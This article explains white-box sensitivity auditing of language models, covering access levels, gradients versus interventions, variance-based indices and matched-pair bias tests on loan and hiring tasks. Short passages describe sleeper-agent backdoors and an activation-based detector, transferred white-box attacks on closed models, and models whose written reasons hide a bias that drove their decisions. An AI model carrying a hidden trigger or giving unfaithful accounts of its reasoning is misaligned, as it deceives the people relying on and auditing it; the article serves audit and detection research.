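# White-box sensitivity auditing of large language models

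## What does an auditor of a language model get to see and change?

White-box sensitivity auditing checks how strongly a language model's output depends on a particular factor, such as a person's gender, by examining or altering the numbers the model computes internally. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. An audit is a structured evaluation of whether a system meets stated requirements. In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) add that an audit should be systematic and independent. They distinguish between audits of the company that builds a model, of the model before its release, and of the applications that other firms build on it.

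*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) works through a case of the last sort. A bank gives a language model a description of a loan applicant, and the model rates the applicant's credit risk as "Good" or "Bad". The applicant's gender must not affect the answer. This is an invariance requirement, which means that the output should stay the same when a given concept changes. The auditor has to find out whether the bank's model meets it. The paper takes its test material from a public German credit dataset of 1,000 applicants, turning each table row of 20 variables, such as housing, age and credit history, into sentences.

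### From a loan application to a label

The model's software first splits the applicant's description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "late" can reflect that "payment" came before it. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list separately. Each step adds its result to the list it started from, so the list is a running total.

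The running total for one token at one layer is an activation, also called the model's internal representation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical mid-sized model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A model of that size computes about 39 million of these numbers for a 300-token loan application before giving a one-word answer. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole application, and researchers often measure activations there.

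Weights are the numbers that the layers use to do all this. They are set during training and are the same for every applicant, whereas activations vary.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's activation into one raw score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Cyberey and colleagues take the probabilities of the tokens "Good" and "Bad" and compute P(Bad) / (P(Good) + P(Bad)). Softmax divides every entry by the same total, which cancels here, so the score depends only on the gap between two logits:

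score = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = logit(Bad) − logit(Good).

A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. The formula leaves out every other word the model might have produced, so a model that puts 1% on "Good", 1% on "Bad" and 98% on something else scores 0.5, the same as a model that splits its probability evenly between the two labels.

Finally, an auditor needs the gradient. For each number in an activation, it gives how fast the output would change if that number rose slightly. One backward pass through the model computes all these rates. The numbers that represent words have a gradient, but the words themselves don't, since there is no token halfway between "male" and "female".

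### Five levels of access

The developer usually decides how much of this machinery an auditor can reach, and the amount varies a lot. The most widely used vocabulary for describing access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues for more access, but its definitions are useful even to readers who disagree.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What this permits in the loan audit |
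|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses | Swap the gender in an application and compare the labels |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Compare scores as well as labels |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any computation on the model, without copying its weights | Read and change activations, compute gradients, train the model further |
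| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and further training, without restriction | The same, on the auditor's own copy if need be |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Check whether past lending decisions went into the training data |

Grey-box access requires far fewer runs of the model than black-box access. Suppose the model labels an applicant "Bad" with probability 0.30. An auditor who sees only labels must estimate that probability by submitting the same application many times and counting the results. After 100 runs, the estimate still has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, too large to detect a one-point difference between the male and female versions of the application. An auditor who sees the token probabilities can measure that difference with one run of each version.

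With de facto white-box access, the auditor sends instructions through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. This arrangement exists because developers fear that their weights will leak. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on those, and submit the finished tests to be run on the real model and data. Such an interface is hard to design because withholding the weights file isn't enough to protect the weights. They note that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters.

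Outside-the-box access is separate from black-, grey- and white-box access. A bank could hand over its training records without letting the auditor query the model, or do the reverse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore treats the other three as cumulative levels and outside-the-box access as its own category. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats time separately, since an auditor with complete access but only one week to use it may find only the obvious problems.

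Authors define these terms differently, and the meaning of grey-box varies most. Casper and colleagues say grey-box access can include some activations, but their list of techniques for each level gives it only attacks guided by token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues let a grey-box auditor observe activations and train the model further on custom data, but require white-box access for changing activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes custom training as outside-the-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has server logs, prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. In the loan study, Cyberey and colleagues call their comparison method black-box because it changes only the text of the application, but it relies on token probabilities, which require grey-box access under the 2024 definitions. In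 an audit report, a list of what the auditor could do is therefore a better guide to the access than the label.

### Reading, differentiating and intervening

An auditor with access to a model's activations can do three different things with them. Let h be the activation at some layer on the last token of an application, and let f be the rest of the model, from that layer up to the score. Suppose the auditor has also found a concept direction v, a direction in activation space along which gender varies.

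Reading means running the model unchanged and computing a quantity such as h · v, which measures how far this applicant's activation h lies towards one end of the gender direction v. Differentiating means computing ∇f(h) · v, the rate at which the score f would change for a tiny step along v. Intervening means adding λv to the activation, where λ sets the size of the push, then running the remaining layers and recording the change in score, f(h + λv) − f(h).

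A successful reading shows that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the label depends on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large review of this research, that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A general-purpose model would be expected to represent gender, if only to get pronouns right, so finding gender inside the bank's model doesn't show that the model is biased. A failed reading is more interesting but also inconclusive, because the classifier may be too weak to detect information that is there. If no classifier could recover gender from the activations, that would be evidence against the label depending on it. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics.

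The gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in one applicant's activation, so it can be misleading about larger ones. For an applicant whose logits have a gap of 6, the loan score is 0.998 and changes by only about 0.0025 per unit of gap. If pushing the activation along the gender direction reduced the gap by 7, to −1, the drop predicted from the gradient would be less than 0.02. The actual score would fall to 0.27, and the label would flip from "Bad" to "Good". Researchers still use gradients heavily because they take little compute. Barez and colleagues describe a method that estimates the importance of every connection in a model from two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas the direct method needs a separate run for each connection.

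Intervention measures the change itself, so it is the closest of these operations to an experiment. But a large enough intervention may produce activations that would never occur in a real application.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried all three operations on one model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed it to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They began with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer into 16,384 components, called features, and ranked these twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-16 lists had 2 features in common and the two top-200 lists had 22, which is far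 more than chance would give but still a small minority.

Next they removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked high flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing those ranked high on both lists.

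Those headline numbers somewhat overstate the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Their ranking also ignored how active each feature was. Features selected for both activity and alignment with the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for features selected for alignment alone. So a probe carries some information about what drives the output, and much of the failure came from a crude way of extracting it.

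An auditor who only reads activations could miss a real dependence as well as infer a false one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, reports that swapping middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from certain activations that no longer affected the answer.

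### Testing a named dependence, or searching for an unknown one

In the loan audit, the auditor knows in advance which concept to test (gender), which output to measure (the risk score) and which inputs to use (applications like those the bank receives), and can set a threshold below which an effect is ignored. Cyberey and colleagues also allow for requirements that an output should depend on something. This matters because a model that called every applicant "Good" would pass the gender test, so a sensible audit would also check that a history of late payments raises the risk score.

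Other audits start without a named concept, because the auditor suspects a harmful behaviour but does not know what it is or what triggers it. Failing to find anything is then weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out. The same difficulty affects any internal method that needs its concepts specified in advance. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods for discovering features without predefined concepts may be more useful when the failures are unknown.

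One example is a sleeper agent, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple detector for such models. They took the average difference in activations between prompts in which the model answers "yes" and "no" to a question like whether it is doing something dangerous, and measured how far other activations lay along that direction. The detector ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Reading the activations, without changing them, was enough because the detector only had to raise an alarm, not explain a decision. However, the result may partly depend on the models tested, because their triggered and ordinary prompts produced such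 different activations that many directions would have separated them. It is unclear how often a flaw that nobody designed would be as easy to detect.

If a bank has trained a general model further on its own lending records, an auditor can also compare the model's internal features before and after that training. Barez and colleagues warn that these comparisons produce false positives, since training can change how a model represents an old feature without adding a new one, so each feature that looks new needs its own test. Still, the comparison could reveal behavior that no requirement mentions and that an audit varying only gender would probably miss, such as marking applicants down when a certain broker's name appears on the form.

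## Where does the idea of sensitivity auditing come from, and how has it been framed?

The loan audit measures how much a score depends on one factor among many, a problem much older than language models. Hydrologists, engineers and economists study it in their own computer models and call the work sensitivity analysis. It grew out of the statistical design of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, as computing power became available. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, define it as the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its uncertain inputs. For example, if a flood model predicts a peak of between two and five metres, a sensitivity analysis would show whether most of that spread comes from the rainfall figures or the shape of the river bed.

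### Dividing up the variance

The simplest measure of sensitivity is a derivative, which is what the gradient in the loan audit gives. It describes the model at a single point. Global measures cover the whole range of the inputs, and the standard one is the Sobol index. Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, write the first-order index of an input xᵢ as

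Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y).

To compute it, we fix xᵢ at one value and average the output y over all the other inputs. We repeat this for every value xᵢ can take, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of y. The result is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were fixed.

If y = 3a + b, where a and b are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output is 4, 2, −2 or −4, and its variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10. The average output is 3 when a is fixed at +1 and −3 when a is fixed at −1. The variance of those two averages is 9, so the index of a is 9/10 = 0.9. The index of b, calculated the same way, is 0.1. The indices add up to 1 because the effects of a and b add without interacting.

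In many models, factors interact. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.2 to the risk score of self-employed women and treats everyone else alike, and that half the applicants are women and half of each sex are self-employed. Gender and self-employment then each have a first-order index of one third. The remaining third belongs to their interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when the two combine. An auditor who starts from a salaried man and changes one factor at a time will miss all of this, because changing only his gender or only his employment doesn't affect the score.

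The total-order index adds to a factor's own share every interaction it takes part in, so gender's index here is two thirds. Puy and colleagues recommend it for identifying inputs that an analyst could fix anywhere in their range without affecting the output's variance. The invariance requirement in the loan audit therefore corresponds to a total-order index of zero. A first-order index of zero would be too weak a test, because a model could penalise self-employed women, favour salaried women by the same amount, and still pass.

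Both indices are shares of the output's variance, so an auditor measuring discrimination also needs to know the size of the effect. If b in the example took the values +3 and −3, the index of a would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, although a would affect y exactly as before. Similarly, a bank whose applicants varied more in other ways would have a smaller index for gender even if it lowered each woman's score by the same amount.

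Changing one factor at a time remains common and is easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from that one factor. But it explores very little of the input space. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that, with ten inputs, every point it can reach lies inside a sphere that fills 0.25% of that space. With twenty, the number of variables in the German credit data, the same formula gives about one part in 40 million. This limited coverage would matter little if the inputs' effects simply added up, but nobody can assume that of a language model. Taking the one-factor steps from many starting points also reduces the problem, and Saltelli and colleagues class such methods as global. For example, swapping the gender in each of 1,000 real applications would detect the penalty on self-employed women, provided the data contained enough of them.

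### From sensitivity analysis to sensitivity auditing

The term "sensitivity auditing" comes from *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012), which proposed it for mathematical models that inform public policy. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2012 and in a journal the next year. Its title quotes a character in Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed* who loses patience with a priest for confusing him in Latin. The paper argues that governments and their advisers sometimes use models to confuse people in the same way.

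It argues against relying on sensitivity analysis alone because an index can only divide uncertainty among the inputs that analysts have listed. Analysts can rarely prove that the list is complete. They also cannot sensibly give a numerical range to some doubts, such as whether the model addresses the right problem, and in policy work these doubts may matter more than everything measurable. Saltelli and colleagues therefore wanted what they call an extended peer community, which includes experts from other disciplines and citizens with a stake in the result, to scrutinise the whole modelling process. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) write in *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* that the word "auditing" expresses the ambition to make a model accountable to people other than its creators.

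The 2012 checklist has seven rules:

1. Check for rhetorical use of the model. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeller can produce almost any conclusion.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those the modellers have forgotten they made.
3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out", which here means understating the uncertainty of the inputs so that the result looks firm.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
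5. Aim for transparency, so that outsiders can reproduce the result.
6. Do the right sums, meaning that the model should address the right problem.
7. Focus the analysis on the key question and explore all the assumptions together.

Later versions reword the last rule as a demand for thorough, state-of-the-art uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.

To illustrate the rule against rhetorical use of models, Lo Piano and colleagues cite global models of irrigation that combine many sub-models and dozens of factors. A straight-line regression on the area of irrigated land reproduces the models' estimates of water withdrawals quite well. For the rule about doing the right sums, Saltelli and colleagues cite Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for nuclear waste in the United States. Its safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeps down through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year.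 Investigators then found, at the depth of the store, a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests, which implied a rate of about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. Varying the seepage rate within its assumed range would not have exposed the error.

The fullest example of assumption hunting concerns Dutch power lines. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead lines. The ministry asked the national public health institute, RIVM, how many cases the lines would account for if the association were causal. RIVM estimated how many homes stood in each magnetic zone near the lines and applied relative risks from pooled international studies. It calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, compared with about 110 cases a year nationwide.

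De Jong and colleagues later examined this calculation and found 35 assumptions, some of which the RIVM report had not stated. A workshop that included RIVM experts ranked them by their likely influence on the result. The assumption that the lines cause leukaemia ranked first. The top five also included the assumptions that a threshold exists and that the current in the year before the case count represents the current while the disease was developing. The participants then scored how well founded each assumption was, and the most influential ones scored worst. The most troublesome assumptions were already built into the epidemiological figures that RIVM used.

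A sensitivity analysis of RIVM's model could have varied the number of homes and the relative risks to give a range around the estimate. It would not have shown that the true answer might be zero unless it had also included causation as a factor. RIVM assumed causation because the ministry had told it to, but people who quote a figure like "half a case a year" can easily leave out its conditions.

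### Turning the audit inward

Cyberey and colleagues adopted the term in January 2026, citing Saltelli's group and saying that they extend the idea to a model's internals. They examine the internals because some concepts are hard to vary in text. An auditor can check whether a hiring model respects a PhD requirement by trying every level of education, because the list is short and definite. The cues to gender cannot be listed this way, since a model can infer gender from an applicant's occupation or turn of phrase even after the auditor has removed every "he" and "she".

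The mathematics of sensitivity analysis carries over easily to language models. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, had already argued that interpreting machine-learning models is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that the machine-learning field had unknowingly reinvented some of its tools. They describe a system as connected models, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next and the analyst may vary any factor. Their examples of factors are input variables and training settings, but a language model split at one of its layers also fits the description. An auditor can therefore measure how sensitive the output is to the activation at that layer, or to one direction within it.

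The rest of sensitivity auditing carries over less well. Cyberey and colleagues adapt their six steps, from describing the context to assessing compliance, from two existing frameworks for auditing algorithms, not from the seven-rule checklist. The steps match that checklist unevenly.

| Rule of 2012 | What the 2026 framework does | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical use | Takes the decision to use a language model as given | No |
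| Assumption hunting | Has the auditor state how, where and by whom the model will be used | Partly |
| Garbage in, garbage out | Ties the size of the internal change to a range measured on the model itself | Partly |
| Find sensitive assumptions first | Lets a bank find a hidden dependence before a regulator or journalist does | Yes |
| Transparency | Opens the model to the auditor, and the researchers publish their code; rejected applicants still see nothing | Partly |
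| The right sums | Derives requirements from regulations, intended use and stakeholders' interests, but leaves the task itself alone | Partly |
| Focused, thorough analysis | Tests one concept against one output, across many applicants | Mostly |

The clearest omission from the 2026 framework is the 2012 rules' concern with the rhetorical use of models. A bank could score the credit data with a short formula that anyone can check, so an auditor following the 2012 rules would start by asking why the bank wants a language model. The 2026 framework has no step for that question, and a bank could use a passed white-box audit to impress people who cannot judge it.

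The framework also drops the extended peer community. Cyberey and colleagues mention job applicants and employers as part of the context and let stakeholders' interests shape the requirements. These people might have something to add, but they take no part in examining the model. Suppose the model gives applicants lower scores for gaps in employment, and more women than men have such gaps because of childbirth. The bank may call this a legitimate use of work history, while the women call it discrimination. Measuring how the score responds to a gender direction can inform that argument but can't settle it.

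The final step compares an average sensitivity score with a threshold, which leaves out uncertainty that can't be quantified. This includes doubts about whether the texts used to find the gender direction capture gender, and whether the labels "Good" and "Bad" mean what the bank thinks they mean. The Dutch case suggests that such doubts can matter more than anything in the calculation.

In the older vocabulary, the 2026 method is mainly a sensitivity analysis of an internal quantity, preceded by the first steps of an audit. Its narrower scope makes the result easier to check, because a steering test produces a number that another team can verify, while two careful teams could apply the seven rules to the same model and reach different verdicts. An auditor could still use the method as the technical analysis that the checklist calls for and cover the other rules by other means.

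### The 2024 argument over access

The case for examining a model's internals came from a separate debate about what auditors need to do their job. In January 2024 Casper and colleagues argued, partly against the industry's position, that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. Google, for instance, had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input–output auditing.

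Their paper lists five weaknesses of black-box testing. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they guess which ones matter and miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They can't study components separately, so they can't tell whether good behaviour comes from the model or from a filter placed after it. Their results depend on how they wrote the tests. The explanations they obtain are unreliable, partly because a language model's account of its own decision often doesn't match what drove it. When they find a fault, they learn little about how to repair it.

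Dependence on test design is probably the most serious of these for the loan audit. A bank that expects auditors to swap "male" and "female" can train its model to ignore those words but still use every other clue to gender.

Casper and colleagues' strongest evidence for internal access concerns attacks, meaning inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Gradients make the search for these inputs far more efficient. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of the time, came from researchers who ran a white-box search on an openly available model and then reused the result on the closed ones. This shows that internal access helps researchers find such inputs, but it is weaker support for the claim that internal access improves the measurement of a bias. Casper and colleagues also describe the tools for interpreting activations as imperfect.

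Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued the opposing case in October of that year. They compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the finished model. The same data, procedure or architecture can lead to many models that behave differently, so an auditor needs evidence from the finished model to learn how the bank's model will treat an applicant. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access to the finished model is the minimum for a meaningful audit. This access exposes few trade secrets, and one standard test can serve every model that takes the same kind of input. They add that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A human hiring manager, by contrast, could act fairly just while the auditor watched.

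The argument about concrete evidence counts against relying on training data but not against white-box access, because the weights belong to the same finished model. Standard tests are a real advantage, since an auditor must extract a new steering vector for each model. Faithfulness to deployed behaviour is also an advantage, since an altered activation may be one that no real application would produce. But "guaranteed" is too strong, because the match holds only for the inputs tested, and only if the developer gives auditors the same model it gives customers and the model doesn't behave differently under test. Cen and Alur leave protection against manipulated audits to future work.

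Cen and Alur's more lasting contribution may be a way to decide how much access an audit needs. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes that the model meets a requirement and looks for evidence strong enough to reject that presumption. The requirement might be that approval rates for two groups differ by no more than a set tolerance. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, concerns the rates at which a tool selects different groups. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access in that case, provided the auditor has a realistic set of applicants, because the law deals with outcomes and not the process behind them. A requirement that gender play no part in the reasoning would be harder to check with black-box access.

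Under the same framing, a developer gains nothing by disclosing more if the law presumes compliance, but if the law presumes non-compliance, the developer has to supply evidence that it complies and may offer access it would otherwise refuse.

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, and they cite Casper and colleagues on the value of internal methods for working out how to fix a fault. The papers still differ on which level of access should be the default and who should have to justify departing from it. Both rely on earlier studies and on analogies, such as car crash tests and nuclear inspections. Researchers have since compared auditors with and without internal access on the same flawed model, which neither paper did.

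## What can an auditor learn by changing only the input?

An auditor who can only send applications to the bank's model can still experiment on it. The standard method is the matched-pair test, in which the auditor submits an application twice, changing only the applicant's name or pronouns, and compares the answers. Economists use a version of this test to study employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than comparable ones with Black-sounding names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) follows their design with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications.

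The method works better on a language model than on an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so researchers have to compare averages over different résumés. With a model, an auditor can submit each version in a fresh session, which keeps no memory of the other, and see both outcomes for the same applicant.

### The group-difference score

Cyberey and colleagues write the result of a matched-pair test as

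Δ(A, B) = Φ(A) − Φ(B),

where Φ(A) is the average outcome when every application carries the cues of group A, and Φ(B) is the average when the same applications carry the cues of group B. In this invented example, A is female, B is male, and the outcome is the model's score for "Bad" credit risk.

| Applicant | Male version | Female version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, no late payments | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
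| Salaried, one late payment | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Self-employed, no late payments | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| Self-employed, one late payment | 0.46 | 0.56 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.37 | +0.03 |

Here Δ is 0.03, so the model rates women as slightly riskier. The male versions alone range from 0.20 to 0.46. Pairing removes this variation, which could easily hide such a small gap in a comparison of four men with four different women.

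Opposite effects can cancel out in Δ, as they can in a first-order index. Δ would be exactly zero if there were three salaried applicants like these (−0.03 on average) for every self-employed one (+0.09). Δ also depends on which outcome the auditor measures. If the bank rejects everyone who scores above 0.5, the swap changes the decision only for the last applicant, which makes the gap in rejection rates 25 percentage points.

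Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar cancellation in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* when they added attributes to existing fairness tests, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". On some tasks, the added attributes caused new errors on some items and corrected old errors on others, while the overall score barely changed. An audit should therefore report the spread of the differences, or at least the differences by subgroup, alongside Δ.

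Pairing is also easy to break by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reran part of a hiring audit with reworded instructions and at first found a penalty of 0.32 points on a five-point scale against Black-sounding names. But in that subsample, those names appeared on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of rewording shrank to 0.01.

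### Separating an effect from chance

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same application can get different labels on different runs. Suppose the model labels an applicant "Bad" with probability 0.30 regardless of gender. An auditor who changes only the applicant's gender and runs each version once will see different labels with probability 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42, even though gender has no effect.

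An auditor can repeat identical prompts to measure how often a model's judgements change by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports this test for models that grade call-centre staff. For Claude 4 Sonnet, counterfactual swaps changed 5.41% of judgements, while repeating the same prompt changed 1.33%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%, so most of its apparent unfairness could be noise.

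Token probabilities remove this problem when the answer is a single label. Free text is harder, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method for such cases called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. They define a token's sensitivity as the change in the whole distribution of answers per unit of change in the token, as that change shrinks towards zero. Since tokens can't change by tiny amounts, they substitute words with similar meanings:

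1. Choose a token and find a few near neighbours. For "defendant", these might be "accused", "respondent" and "litigant". Rauba and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest them.
2. Sample many answers to the original prompt, and many to each prompt with a neighbour swapped in. Their code uses 40 by default.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together.
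4. Compute the energy distance, E = 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an original answer and a swapped one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average distance among the swapped ones.
5. Pool the two sets of answers, shuffle them into two new groups, and recompute E. After 500 shuffles, the share that gives an E at least as large as the real one is the p-value.
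6. Average the results over the neighbours and over every place where the token occurs.

If the swap has no effect, answers to the two prompts differ about as much as answers to one prompt differ among themselves, and E is close to zero. For example, if A is 0.19, B is 0.10 and C is 0.12, then E is 2 × 0.19 − (0.10 + 0.12) = 0.16. The shuffling shows whether 0.16 is larger than chance would produce.

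In one of the paper's examples, a clinical note, even the five highest-scoring words had no statistically significant effect, so an auditor who looked only at the ranking would have worried about them needlessly. However, the final averages can mislead, because an average of several p-values isn't itself a valid p-value. Also, the definition divides by the size of the change but the algorithm doesn't, so a token may score highly just because its neighbours are further away in meaning.

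As it stands, the method is also a poor test of the bank's invariance requirement. Swapping "female" for a near neighbour such as "woman" leaves the applicant's gender unchanged. The auditor would have to choose "male" deliberately, which the method allows. Its main use is to scan a prompt for words that matter unexpectedly, which takes a lot of computation. A 300-token application with three neighbours per token and 40 answers per neighbour requires 36,000 answers.

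### Searching for biases nobody listed

A matched-pair test can only find a bias that somebody thought to test for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the step of proposing biases to test. Their pipeline sorts a task's inputs into ten clusters and gives three from each, without the audited model's answers, to a language model, which proposes concepts that might sway a decision. Another language model then writes two versions of each input, one with more of the concept and one with less. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed concepts because the edits also changed something else.

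The audited model decides each case once per version, and the pipeline counts the pairs in which the decision flips. Chance alone would produce flips in both directions about equally often. Suppose 100 pairs out of 1,000 flip, 70 in favour of women and 30 in favour of men. The effect is (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the two counts, and a 70–30 split is very unlikely if gender doesn't matter. Because the pipeline tries dozens of concepts per model, it divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of concepts.

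Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. It flagged 52 biases, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The pipeline also found effects that an audit limited to gender and race would have missed. In the loan task, the approval rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B was 4.8 points higher for applications in flawless English than for the same applications with grammatical errors, and 4.4 points higher for formal applications than for casual ones. In hiring, Alibaba's QwQ-32B favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

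The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, so Arcuschin and colleagues could check whether they cited the concept. They kept a bias only if the model cited the concept in at most 30% of the pairs where its decision flipped. In one pair, a janitor with a credit score of 567 reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspicious for a janitor and rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it strong and approved him when the application described him as African American. The model cited ethnicity in 1.7% of all the flipped pairs for this concept.

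A single pair like this proves little, because the decision might have flipped by chance. Chance flips also affect the 30% rule. In the example of 100 flips, about 60 would be expected by chance, and a model that honestly reported its reasons wouldn't cite gender in those. Its citation rate could fall below 30% even if it cited gender in most of the other 40. Chance flips are less of a worry when the citation rate is as low as 1.7%.

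The pipeline did well on a test with known answers. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias and either hide it or state it openly. The pipeline found 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But a model with no flagged biases isn't necessarily neutral, because the pipeline excludes concepts that the model's responses cite often, and even a remark that ethnicity is irrelevant counts as citing it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had no flagged biases in admissions, but its responses mentioned applicants' demographics so often that the pipeline excluded 87% of concepts before testing them.

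Newer models may also behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the names on applications for jobs, credit and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black- and White-sounding names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to +0.2, which excludes an effect of three points. Both the models and the cues differ from those in the earlier study by Arcuschin and colleagues, which sometimes stated ethnicity outright.

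Automated searches can find examples of bias but can't show how common it is. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, collected 506 everyday scenarios in which a model chose differently when playing people of different race, gender or politics. They measured each gap as the highest group's rate minus the lowest's. If every simulated person in six groups of 20 were equally likely to choose either option, this formula would still give an average gap of about 28 percentage points. They tested each gap against chance, but they also let the search regenerate a failed scenario up to three times without correcting for the extra attempts. They acknowledge that the collection doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

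### What a swap identifies

An input swap is a causal experiment. The auditor changes one detail in a set of applications, holds everything else fixed and compares the model's outputs. The average difference is the total effect of that change on those applications, through every route in the model, whether or not anyone understands them. If a bank's model rejects more applicants when "he" becomes "she", no finding about its activations could overturn that result. Researchers also use input edits to grade explanations of a model's behaviour, as in *Would this change your answer?* (2026).

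Changing only the name in an application doesn't show why a model responds differently. The model might infer the applicant's race or social class from the name, and Vohra and Ravikiran note that their design can't separate the two.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that any text edit meant to change a concept also changes the wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those involved gender. Checking for random variation between runs wasn't enough, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

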